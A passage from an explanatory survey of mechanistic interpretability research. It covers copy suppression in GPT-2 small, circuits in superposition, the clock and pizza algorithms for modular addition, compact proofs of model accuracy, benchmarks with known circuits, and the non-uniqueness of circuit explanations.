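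Head 10.7 seems to hurt name prediction because the copied token it suppresses is the right answer. Ablating the name movers leaves the two negative heads with less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation from later heads to these negative heads.

The head's weights fit this description. The researchers calculated which logits the head lowers most when it attends to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The researchers also calculated which token the head attends to most when the model is predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token.

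The test of the head on ordinary text used OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The sample came from the 5% of predictions where the head reduced the loss most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token from the context, and the head attended to that token and lowered that token's logit.

### Deleting everything else the head does

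At each position, the head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token it attends to, weighted by attention. McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything from this sum except copy suppression:

1. Find the 5% of context tokens that the model currently considers most likely to come next. To read off these predictions, multiply the residual stream just before the head by the matrix that normally produces the final logits.
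2. Keep the vectors from those tokens, and replace all the others with averages.
3. From each vector that remains, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

They then compare this with mean-ablating the head's whole direct contribution to the logits:

effect explained = 1 − D_CS / D_mean

D_CS is the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions when only copy suppression remains in the head. D_mean is the same divergence when the head's direct contribution is replaced by its average. The researchers average both over OpenWebText before dividing. A score of 76.9% therefore means that deleting everything the head does directly except copy suppression changes the predictions 23.1% as much as replacing its whole direct contribution with the average. The score excludes the head's effects through later components, but most of the head's effect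 on the loss is direct.

The same study includes several variations on this test, and the results range from 25% to 95%.

| What the test keeps or measures | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions, KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Only the restriction on which tokens count | 95.2% |
| Only the restriction on what the head writes | 81.1% |
| Both, on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most | 88.1% |
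| Both, average change in loss | 82% |
| Both, average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted tokens alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | 61% |

### All text, or only where the head matters

The 76.9% covers all of the sampled text, but it weights each prediction by how much the head affects it. Suppose removing a head causes a divergence of 0.01 on each of 90 predictions and 0.81 on each of ten others, for a total of 9. If a mechanism explains none of the divergence on the first 90 predictions and 90% of it on the other ten, the remaining divergence is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the score is 1 − 1.71/9 = 81%. Scoring each prediction separately and averaging would give 9%.

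Head 10.7 shows a milder version of this pattern. Copy suppression explains 88.1% of its effect on the top 1% of predictions, so the score for the other 99% taken together must be below the overall 76.9%.

The results for loss support the same conclusion. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average change in loss. If the ablation raises the loss by 0.1 on one prediction and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the average change is 0 and the explanation looks perfect. This matters here because the head hurts almost as many predictions as it helps. Ignoring the direction of each change lowers the score from 82% to 45%, although it is still 73.3% on the 1% of predictions with the most extreme changes. Copy suppression explains the head's strong effects well, but its many small effects much less well.

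KL divergence is also insensitive to some of those small effects. If the head changes the logit of a very unlikely token that turns out to be correct, the loss changes but the divergence hardly does. McDougall and colleagues found more predictions of this kind than of the opposite kind, which is one reason for the lower score on loss.

Another problem is that the ablation preserves much of the effect of heads that have nothing to do with copy suppression. Many of the other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% under the same restrictions. Head 10.7 scored highest, but its 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if the other heads had scored near 0.

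### What the other 23% might be

Part of the remainder is probably copy suppression in a broader sense. After "America's private prisons", the head suppresses "prison" as well as "prisons". When it attends strongly to a token, that token is often among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token is a close variant of it, such as a plural, a different capitalisation or another form of the same verb. The main ablation keeps only the part of each vector that acts on the exact token, so it discards some of the suppression of these variants.

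The explanation is weakest on when the head attends to a token and how strongly. The main ablation keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter, so it doesn't test whether the explanation can predict those weights. A stricter test recalculated the attention using only how strongly the residual stream predicts each context token, without restricting what the head writes. This explained 25% of the effect, or 61% when the test also counted predictions of related words and fitted a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

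They concluded from this test that the head has other important functions, but many of the worst failures looked like copy suppression that the calculation had missed. Among 6,000 predictions, the 57 with the largest remaining error included 39 in which the head attended most to a capitalised word. The head's queries contain something besides the predicted token, and the team doesn't know what it represents. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their summary of the work, calls this the project's main limitation.

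Copy suppression also occurs in other models. The team used the calculation from weights to find two similar heads in GPT-2 Medium, and they found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher and colleagues) studied heads that help a model state a known fact when the prompt contradicts it. These heads seem to suppress copying in general, since strengthening them can also suppress correct facts. These results support copy suppression as a general mechanism, but they don't test the 76.9% figure.

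A head with one main job may also be unusual. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained networks that rewrite a layer's attention output as a sum of a few learned features, then inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two things. They checked one of these, head 10.2, without using the learned features. It copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses. On both tasks, ablating it affected the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

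The 90% is a rough estimate because it depends on people judging whether ten features are related and on how broadly they define a job. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer, 5.1 and 5.5, which look redundant if the job is continuing repeated text. But head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. When Kissane and colleagues changed the text so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted continuation fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

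### Capacity in the strict sense

A head in GPT-2 small has only 64 dimensions for its output, and copy suppression has to work for about 50,000 tokens. The tokens must therefore share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues give a formula for how much of a dimension each one gets. If a layer represents feature i with the vector wᵢ, that feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared overlap of the feature's vector with itself. The denominator is the sum of that vector's squared overlaps with every feature's vector, including its own. A feature whose vector is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and two features with identical vectors have a capacity of 1/2 each.

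For three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, each vector's overlap with itself is 1 and its overlap with either of the others is cos 120° = −1/2. Each feature therefore has a capacity of

1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The cost is interference. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, reading off the second gives −1/2 instead of 0. A later neuron that outputs 0 for any negative input would remove this error, but positive errors would get through.

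Training can divide capacity unevenly among features. Scherlis and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when a little extra capacity would help every partly represented feature equally. Very important features get a whole dimension, and unimportant ones get nothing. In their toy model, features share dimensions only if they are usually near 0 and occasionally large. They measure this pattern by the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature whose variance is 1. With k = 5 and two dimensions, features with importances of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.4 would get capacities of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

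If we count the suppression of each token as one feature of head 10.7, the average capacity per feature is at most 64 / 50,000, or about 0.0013. Even if these features together fill all 64 dimensions, other jobs could use the same dimensions, with some interference. Copy suppression's share of the head's effect therefore need not be close to its share of the capacity.

### Fitting many circuits into one network

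Capacity in this sense applies to the features a layer represents, but a circuit also needs weights to compute with them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed networks of width d that can imitate logic circuits of width about d^1.5. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in the later *Circuits in Superposition*, worked out how to pack many small networks into a larger one with too few neurons for each to have its own set, assuming that only a few of the small networks are active on any input.

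The original calculation of how many small circuits fit in a larger network underestimated how errors grow from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected this with a different construction and reached much the same conclusion. The construction puts T small circuits of width d, with at most z active at once, inside a network of width D. All of them are stacks of MLP layers with the same depth.

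Each circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D², which gives a first limit of about D²/d² circuits if they are unrelated. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network could hold only D/d. With D = 100,000 and d = 10, these limits are 100 million and 10,000.

The construction stores copies of each small neuron in several neurons of the large network and averages them to recover the small neuron's value. It arranges the copies so that two small neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. With ten copies, a conflict with one other circuit can therefore corrupt only one of the ten values being averaged.

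Suppose a network has D = 100,000 large neurons and T = 100,000 circuits, each made of d = 10 small neurons, with ten copies of each small neuron. Each circuit then uses 100 large neurons, or 0.1% of the total, and each large neuron serves 100 circuits. Ablating one circuit's 100 neurons would also remove about a tenth of the copies in roughly 1,000 others. A circuit's share of the neurons can therefore be much larger than its share of the network's computation.

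### Why noise sets the limit

The circuits interfere because they share neurons. Let the activity of an active circuit have size 1. On average, a fraction d/D of its squared activity spills over into any other circuit. If the contributions of the z active circuits are independent, their squares add up, so each inactive circuit picks up a squared error of

z × d/D

This would do little harm if inactive circuits could be ignored, but their weights are still in the network. In the next layer, each of the roughly T inactive circuits processes its error, and a fraction d/D of the squared result reaches any given active circuit. The squared error there is

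T × (z d/D) × (d/D) = z T d² / D²

For the signal to remain larger than the typical error, T has to be well below D² / (z d²). Some combinations of active circuits also produce much more interference than average. Protecting every combination lowers the limit by a further factor of about z log T, which gives

T_max ≈ D² / (z² d²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the network thus roughly quadruples the number of circuits that fit, if their size and the number active stay the same. A network can store far more features than this if it never computes with them, because that number grows exponentially with D.

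Without noise suppression, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Td/D). The construction suppresses noise by keeping the neurons of inactive circuits below their firing threshold, so small errors disappear except in neurons that an active circuit also uses. The error in active circuits still accumulates, but much more slowly. For the example above with four active circuits, the typical errors, ignoring constant factors, are as follows.

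| Layer | With suppression | Without suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

Without suppression, the error is twice as large as the signal by the fifth layer. Even with suppression, the worst-case error across all combinations of four circuits is about nine times the typical error, so it would be as large as the signal by the fourth layer. Deeper networks therefore have room for fewer circuits or need better error correction.

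### What researchers have measured in language models

The scores for head 10.7 and the estimate that 90% of heads have several jobs come from measurements on GPT-2 small, a trained language model. Scherlis and colleagues calculated capacities only in toy models. The limit on T is a theoretical result about circuits with assumed properties, and Linsefors and Bushnaq did not measure T, d or z in a language model. Their network has no attention heads or residual stream, and its circuits don't share parts or pass results to each other.

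*Rotations in Superposition* tests the theory using hand-written weights that make each small circuit rotate a two-dimensional input under some condition. For T circuits of width d in a network of width D, the construction worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. Superposition is needed only when T is greater than D/d, so D must be more than 250 times d for both conditions to hold. At D/d = 1,000, for example, the network could hold up to 4,000 circuits instead of 1,000. The networks small enough to run on the researcher's laptop allowed little superposition.

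Linsefors expects that in real networks computing in superposition, each circuit also uses only a small fraction of the neurons, because every neuron that lets a signal through lets noise through too. There is little evidence for this so far. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model with dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions generally rely on weights that are mostly zero. In Linsefors's own preliminary experiments, models with one computational layer didn't learn sparse connections until she added noise to the inputs to imitate the interference that a later layer would receive.

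## Small networks trained on one task: accounting for nearly everything

In a language model, most of what a circuit leaves out probably serves other tasks. If a network has learned only one task, its circuit could in principle be the whole network. Anything left over is noise, another mechanism for the same task, or the result of a mistake in the explanation. Researchers have tried to account for everything in a few such networks, mostly ones that do arithmetic.

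### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The model must add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

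The model solves the task by placing the numbers on a circle, where 113 steps lead back to the start. It turns the number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as the two coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

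For every candidate answer c, the model combines these into

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

which is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. This last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input and can be stored in the weights. Adding the angles is harder because it requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention can do this, since a head multiplies values by attention weights. Two of the four heads supply such products, while the other two mainly make the embeddings larger.

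A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, although it scores −0.990 with k = 35. The model adds up the cosines for five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the one off by 8 would score about 1.4.

### Deleting everything but five frequencies

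The researchers checked how well the formulas fit at each stage of the model.

| Stage | Proposed form | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of the four heads | Waves of one frequency per head | 97.9–99.1% of variance |
| MLP neurons | Products and sums of waves of one frequency | Over 85% of variance for 433 of 512 neurons |
| What the output weights read from the MLP | cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) | 93.2–98.2% of variance |
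| Weights from neurons to logits | Ten directions, two per key frequency | Error under 0.55% of the matrix's size |
| Logits | Weighted sum of five cosines | 95% of variance |

To find out whether the other 5% matters, they split the logits by frequency. For each candidate answer, the logits for all pairs of inputs form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns. A Fourier transform rewrites this table exactly as a sum of waves in a and b. The split gives two measures:

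- Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies remain.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed and everything else stays.

These are a sufficiency test and a necessity test, but they act on parts of the output instead of on heads or neurons. The table shows results of similar ablations on the finished model.

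| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete all waves in the logits except those at key frequencies | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with five fitted cosines | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

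Deleting the remainder of the logits lowers the loss by 70%, so on balance the remainder was slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions raises the loss above ln 113, or 4.73, the loss from guessing. Four more models with different random starting weights showed the same pattern.

No circuit in GPT-2 small comes close to this result, but the test is easy to pass in one respect. The intact model gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. The restricted model recovers 100.000004% of the loss, measured against random guessing, but a much cruder explanation with a loss of 0.01 would still score 99.8%.

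A model can also perform well when the formula doesn't fit its logits well. Nanda and colleagues trained another model on 80% of the pairs, and it got more than 99.95% of the answers right, but its key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in its logits.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) uses the original model as a case study for checking each step of an explanation, not just its final output. The intermediate steps produce continuous values, so the check first has to convert them to discrete ones.

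### A remainder full of memorised answers

Earlier in training, the remainder accounts for much more of the model's performance. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the model memorises its training pairs and doesn't use the key frequencies. Excluded loss falls along with training loss, which means the remainder is producing the right answers.

Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly change. The model is replacing memorised answers with rotation, and for a while its weights contain both mechanisms. Test loss then drops suddenly as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removes most of the memorised answers by about 14,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

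The two measures use frequencies that the researchers identified in the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers typically apply such measures to earlier stages of training only after they know the final mechanism. Nanda and colleagues could not use their measures to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

### Another algorithm with the same accuracy

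A network can also reach perfect accuracy with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. Their example network with normal attention used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. In a second network, they held the attention weights constant, so its heads could not multiply, and this network used an algorithm they call the Pizza.

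The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

½ (cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network works out which line the midpoint is closest to, much like finding the right slice of a pizza. This takes absolute values instead of products, and ReLU neurons, which output 0 for any negative input, can compute absolute values easily. For one frequency, the logits of the two algorithms are

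Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the extra factor is close to 0. The Pizza algorithm then gives all the answers nearly the same score.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to identify the algorithm. They measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference, and divided that by how much it varies among all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the network with normal attention. They also measured whether a logit responds in the same way to small changes in the two embeddings. The responses should match in the Pizza algorithm because it adds the embeddings, whereas the Clock algorithm multiplies them. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with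 normal attention.

Variance explained would have been a less reliable guide. When the researchers kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. Someone who tried only the Clock formula might have mistaken the other 25% for noise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows the same problem with artificial logits, where the waves of either algorithm explain 81% of the variance in logits made with the other.

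The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. When the researchers blended normal and fixed attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of normal attention increased, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Many networks learned neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work.

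*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single description for the different solutions networks learn. It also notes that networks with one MLP layer and no attention have learned every available frequency, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer. If every frequency is a key frequency, there are none to remove when computing restricted loss, and splitting key from non-key frequencies no longer separates a circuit from a remainder.

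### Small copies that repair rare failures

The network with fixed attention runs several copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. With only its largest circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right, and it failed when a and b differed by particular amounts, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The Clock network reached 100% with three circles.

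Zhong and colleagues found three more circles in the Pizza network, each paired with one of the main ones. Numbers on opposite sides of a main circle are close together on its partner, so the partner works best where the main circle fails. Removing all three partners lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, which is about ten more errors on the 3,481 pairs. The partners have a clear structure, even though their effect on an average score looks like noise. The researchers think the partners were more useful early in training and that weight decay later shrank them.

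*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later found that small frequency components are also useful inside the MLP. It studied a Pizza network in which a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs. Surprisingly, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula.

The difference came from each neuron's second-largest frequency, which is almost always double its main one. Yip and colleagues calculated that this part adds to the logits an amount proportional to

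−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so the second part raises the correct answer's logit where the main part is weak. When a equals b, the main part is strongest and the second part subtracts from it. The logits therefore depend less on the difference between a and b, as in the Clock algorithm. An explanation that treated everything except the main frequency as noise would describe almost all of each neuron's input but get the form of the logits wrong.

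### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablation results are averages, so they can miss a part of the network that matters on only a few inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all its inputs, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Researchers studied 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but one of these is the largest of the four in only about 0.01% of sequences. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of sequences.

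A proof consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is the amount of computation the program needs.

The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. An explanation is useful if it allows a shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

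One shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it reads from the four numbers. For the sequence 5, 50, 20, 30, the proof checks simpler sequences that also contain 50 and end in 30, but have only one other number, such as 5 or 20. If the model gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. This leaves roughly 64³ cases, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each.

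Still shorter proofs assume the most harmful small number instead of checking each one, since the explanation implies that numbers well below the maximum have little effect on the head. They also find the worst case for different parts of the model separately.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
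| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without correcting for averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures the remainder in a new way, by counting how many numbers are still needed to describe the model's behaviour in full if the proof's assumptions are correct. Without an explanation, a full description requires a logit for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The explanation behind the second proof reduces this to about 16,000.

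Bounding parts of a model separately weakens the guarantee. Suppose, as an invented example, that one part adds 5 to the right answer's lead on input X and 1 on input Y, while another part subtracts 1 on X and adds 3 on Y. The lead is 4 on both inputs, but the separate worst cases, 1 and −1, add up to 0, so the proof can't guarantee a right answer on either. The correction for averages moves the predictable portion of one part into the other before the worst cases are calculated. In the experiment, it raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

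### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", because it sets the unexplained parts to the values that do the most damage. Mean and resample ablation use ordinary values instead, and the difference can be large.

For example, the attention scores depend slightly on where a number appears in the sequence. Zeroing this effect left the average accuracy unchanged at about 99.9%, so it would look irrelevant in an ablation test, but a proof still has to account for it. Consecutive numbers differ by about 1.24 in attention score, and a typical position effect is 0.31. If position raises the smaller number's score by 0.31 and lowers the larger one's by the same amount, the difference shrinks to 0.62. The head then attends to the larger number 1.9 times as much as to the smaller one, instead of 3.4 times.

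Many small errors are harder to bound tightly than one large error. A hundred independent errors of size 0.1 typically add up to about 1, because most of them cancel. Unless we can show that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 10. It then can't guarantee a right answer with a lead of 5, even though the errors would be unlikely to change that answer in practice.

The model computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. One direction in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so it describes the product very well. The researchers tried to shorten the proof by simplifying each matrix before multiplying, but the possible error in the product was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in real networks, and suggest that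 guarantees for typical cases might be easier to achieve.

A low bound can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the proof is crude. The bound fell from 95.3% to 70.2% for the same models, with the same basic account of how they work. The quality of the explanation also affects the bound. Among proofs of the same length that used the one-direction approximation, bounds were higher for models that the approximation fitted better.

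Unlike sampling, a proof can't overlook rare failures. A model with 99.92% accuracy gets about 13,000 of 16.8 million sequences wrong, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one of these on average. A wrong explanation can inflate a causal scrubbing score but not the proven bound, because the proof holds whether or not the explanation is true.

### Proofs for an MLP and for other operations

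The models that find the largest number have no MLP, so Yip and colleagues applied the compact proofs approach to modular addition models, which do. Earlier work had shown what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had checked this by running the MLP on every input. By the standard of compact proofs, that check explains nothing about how the MLP computes its output.

In their account, the MLP estimates an area. For each key frequency, the neurons have different phases φ, meaning that their waves start at different points. Together they approximate the integral

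∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

over a full circle of phases. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. The weights match this closely, because the phase of a neuron's output is almost exactly twice the phase of its input.

For the four key frequencies, the actual error of this approximation was 3 to 5% over all inputs. Without checking every input, the researchers could prove only upper bounds of 48 to 70%. Even the best bound was more than ten times the actual error, mainly because the neurons are unevenly spaced and the researchers had no efficient way to show how much the resulting errors cancel.

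*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives better guarantees on a related task. The networks learned to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so 14,400 pairs are possible. Two earlier explanations of these networks disagreed, and neither could be turned into a useful bound on accuracy.

In the new explanation, the logit for a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, much as the Clock logits depend only on a+b−c. The proof uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If that difference is too small to close the gap, the real network must also give the right answer.

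The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took a third of the time needed to run every input. The explanation must be close to complete in those networks. For the other 55%, we can't tell from the lower bounds whether the explanation is wrong or the proof is too loose.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) construct idealised ReLU networks for modular addition from regular waves and prove that they become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows. This establishes that the algorithm works, but a trained network still has to be compared with the ideal one, as Wu and colleagues did.

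*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies proof methods to circuits in image models. Its algorithms search for circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or when activations outside the circuit vary within set limits. These circuits were much more robust than those found by standard methods. The guarantee covers only the chosen region, whereas the proofs for the arithmetic networks cover every input.

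## Networks whose true circuit is known

Ablation tests don't give the guarantee a proof does, and nobody can check whether they find the true circuit in GPT-2 small, because nobody knows what that circuit is. Some researchers have therefore built networks whose circuits they know in advance. Others have listed every possible circuit in networks with a handful of neurons and found that many different circuits can get a perfect score.

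### Building a network around a circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a program written in RASP, a simple language for describing computations that a transformer can carry out, into the weights of a transformer. One such program reverses a short sequence of tokens. Because the compiler puts each step of the program into particular components, researchers know the true circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that its search recovered the true circuits of two compiled models perfectly.

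Compiled models are unusually easy to search. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of these models' weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. To get more natural networks, they used gradient descent to train 86 small transformers, each to contain a chosen circuit. Eighty-five of the circuits come from RASP programs, and the other is a simplified version of the name-prediction circuit.

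They started from an existing method called interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of the known circuit to a component of the new transformer:

1. Choose two inputs and run the known circuit on the first, but give one step the value it would have on the second.
2. Do the same in the transformer, using the component assigned to that step.
3. Adjust the transformer's weights to bring the two outputs closer together.

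Interchange intervention training swaps the activations only of components that have an assigned step, so the spare components can end up contributing to the output. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2 and its assigned component does this correctly. One spare component could add x and another could subtract it. These would cancel out, so the output would be right after every swap, but ablating either spare component alone would change it. *InterpBench* uses a stricter version that also swaps the activations of spare components and penalises any effect on the output.

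After strict training, resample or mean ablation of components outside the intended circuit had little effect. Zero ablation of some of these components did have an effect, which could mean the intended circuits are not entirely correct. The effect could also be harmless, since the training allows these components to add a constant, which zero ablation removes.

### How well searches find the true edges

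Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of these models. They scored each method by how often it ranks a true edge above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, did significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that adds up gradients at several points. Plain EAP did poorly. Subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the model's components, had looked about as good as ACDC when researchers used circuits found by hand as the answer key. Here, a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen probing score about 74% of the time.

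The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. The models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right output, and small gradients disadvantage methods that rely on a single gradient. Each model also performs only one task. A method that fails on these models will probably fail on a language model too, but success on them is weaker evidence that the method will work on a language model.

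A circuit can be faithful without having the right edges. The true circuit of a compiled model performs exactly as well as the whole model, so it gets a perfect score. Researchers usually have to infer the right circuit from a high score, which is less reliable. In the models trained without the stricter penalty, the assigned components passed every swap test on held-out inputs, but components outside the circuit still affected the output.

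### 85 perfect circuits for one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking the output. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer.

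They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates. A neuron counts as an AND gate, for example, if its activations can be split into a high and a low range that match the gate's output. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

Starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and looked for groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

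When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because less of the network was spare. The parts of a language model are needed for far more tasks, so they may leave less room for alternative readings than the XOR network does.

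The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could list the circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. Any of these combined with all of the earlier layers is a working circuit for the full network.

The count of 85 probably overstates the number of distinct circuits. The search required circuits to give correct answers but not to be minimal, so some of the 85 may just be smaller circuits with harmless connections added. Still, if several circuits work, the share of the network that "the circuit" uses is not a single number. For example, an invented network with 20 connections and three perfect circuits could have three different shares.

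| Circuit | Connections |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 10 |

The smallest circuits contain 25% of the connections, which is the smallest share that is enough for the task. Only 10% of the connections are in all three circuits, and this is a lower limit on the share the task requires. The 50% that are in at least one circuit include every route that could perform the task. None of these figures measures how much each route contributes when the whole network is running.

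### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, even when they include strict causal tests. They consider the reply that this doesn't matter as long as an explanation is useful, for example because it predicts what the model will do or helps people control it. This works well if the aim is only to predict outputs. But circuits A and B above predict different effects of deleting connection 4, and at most one can be right. Usefulness therefore becomes a stricter criterion once it includes predicting the effects of changes.

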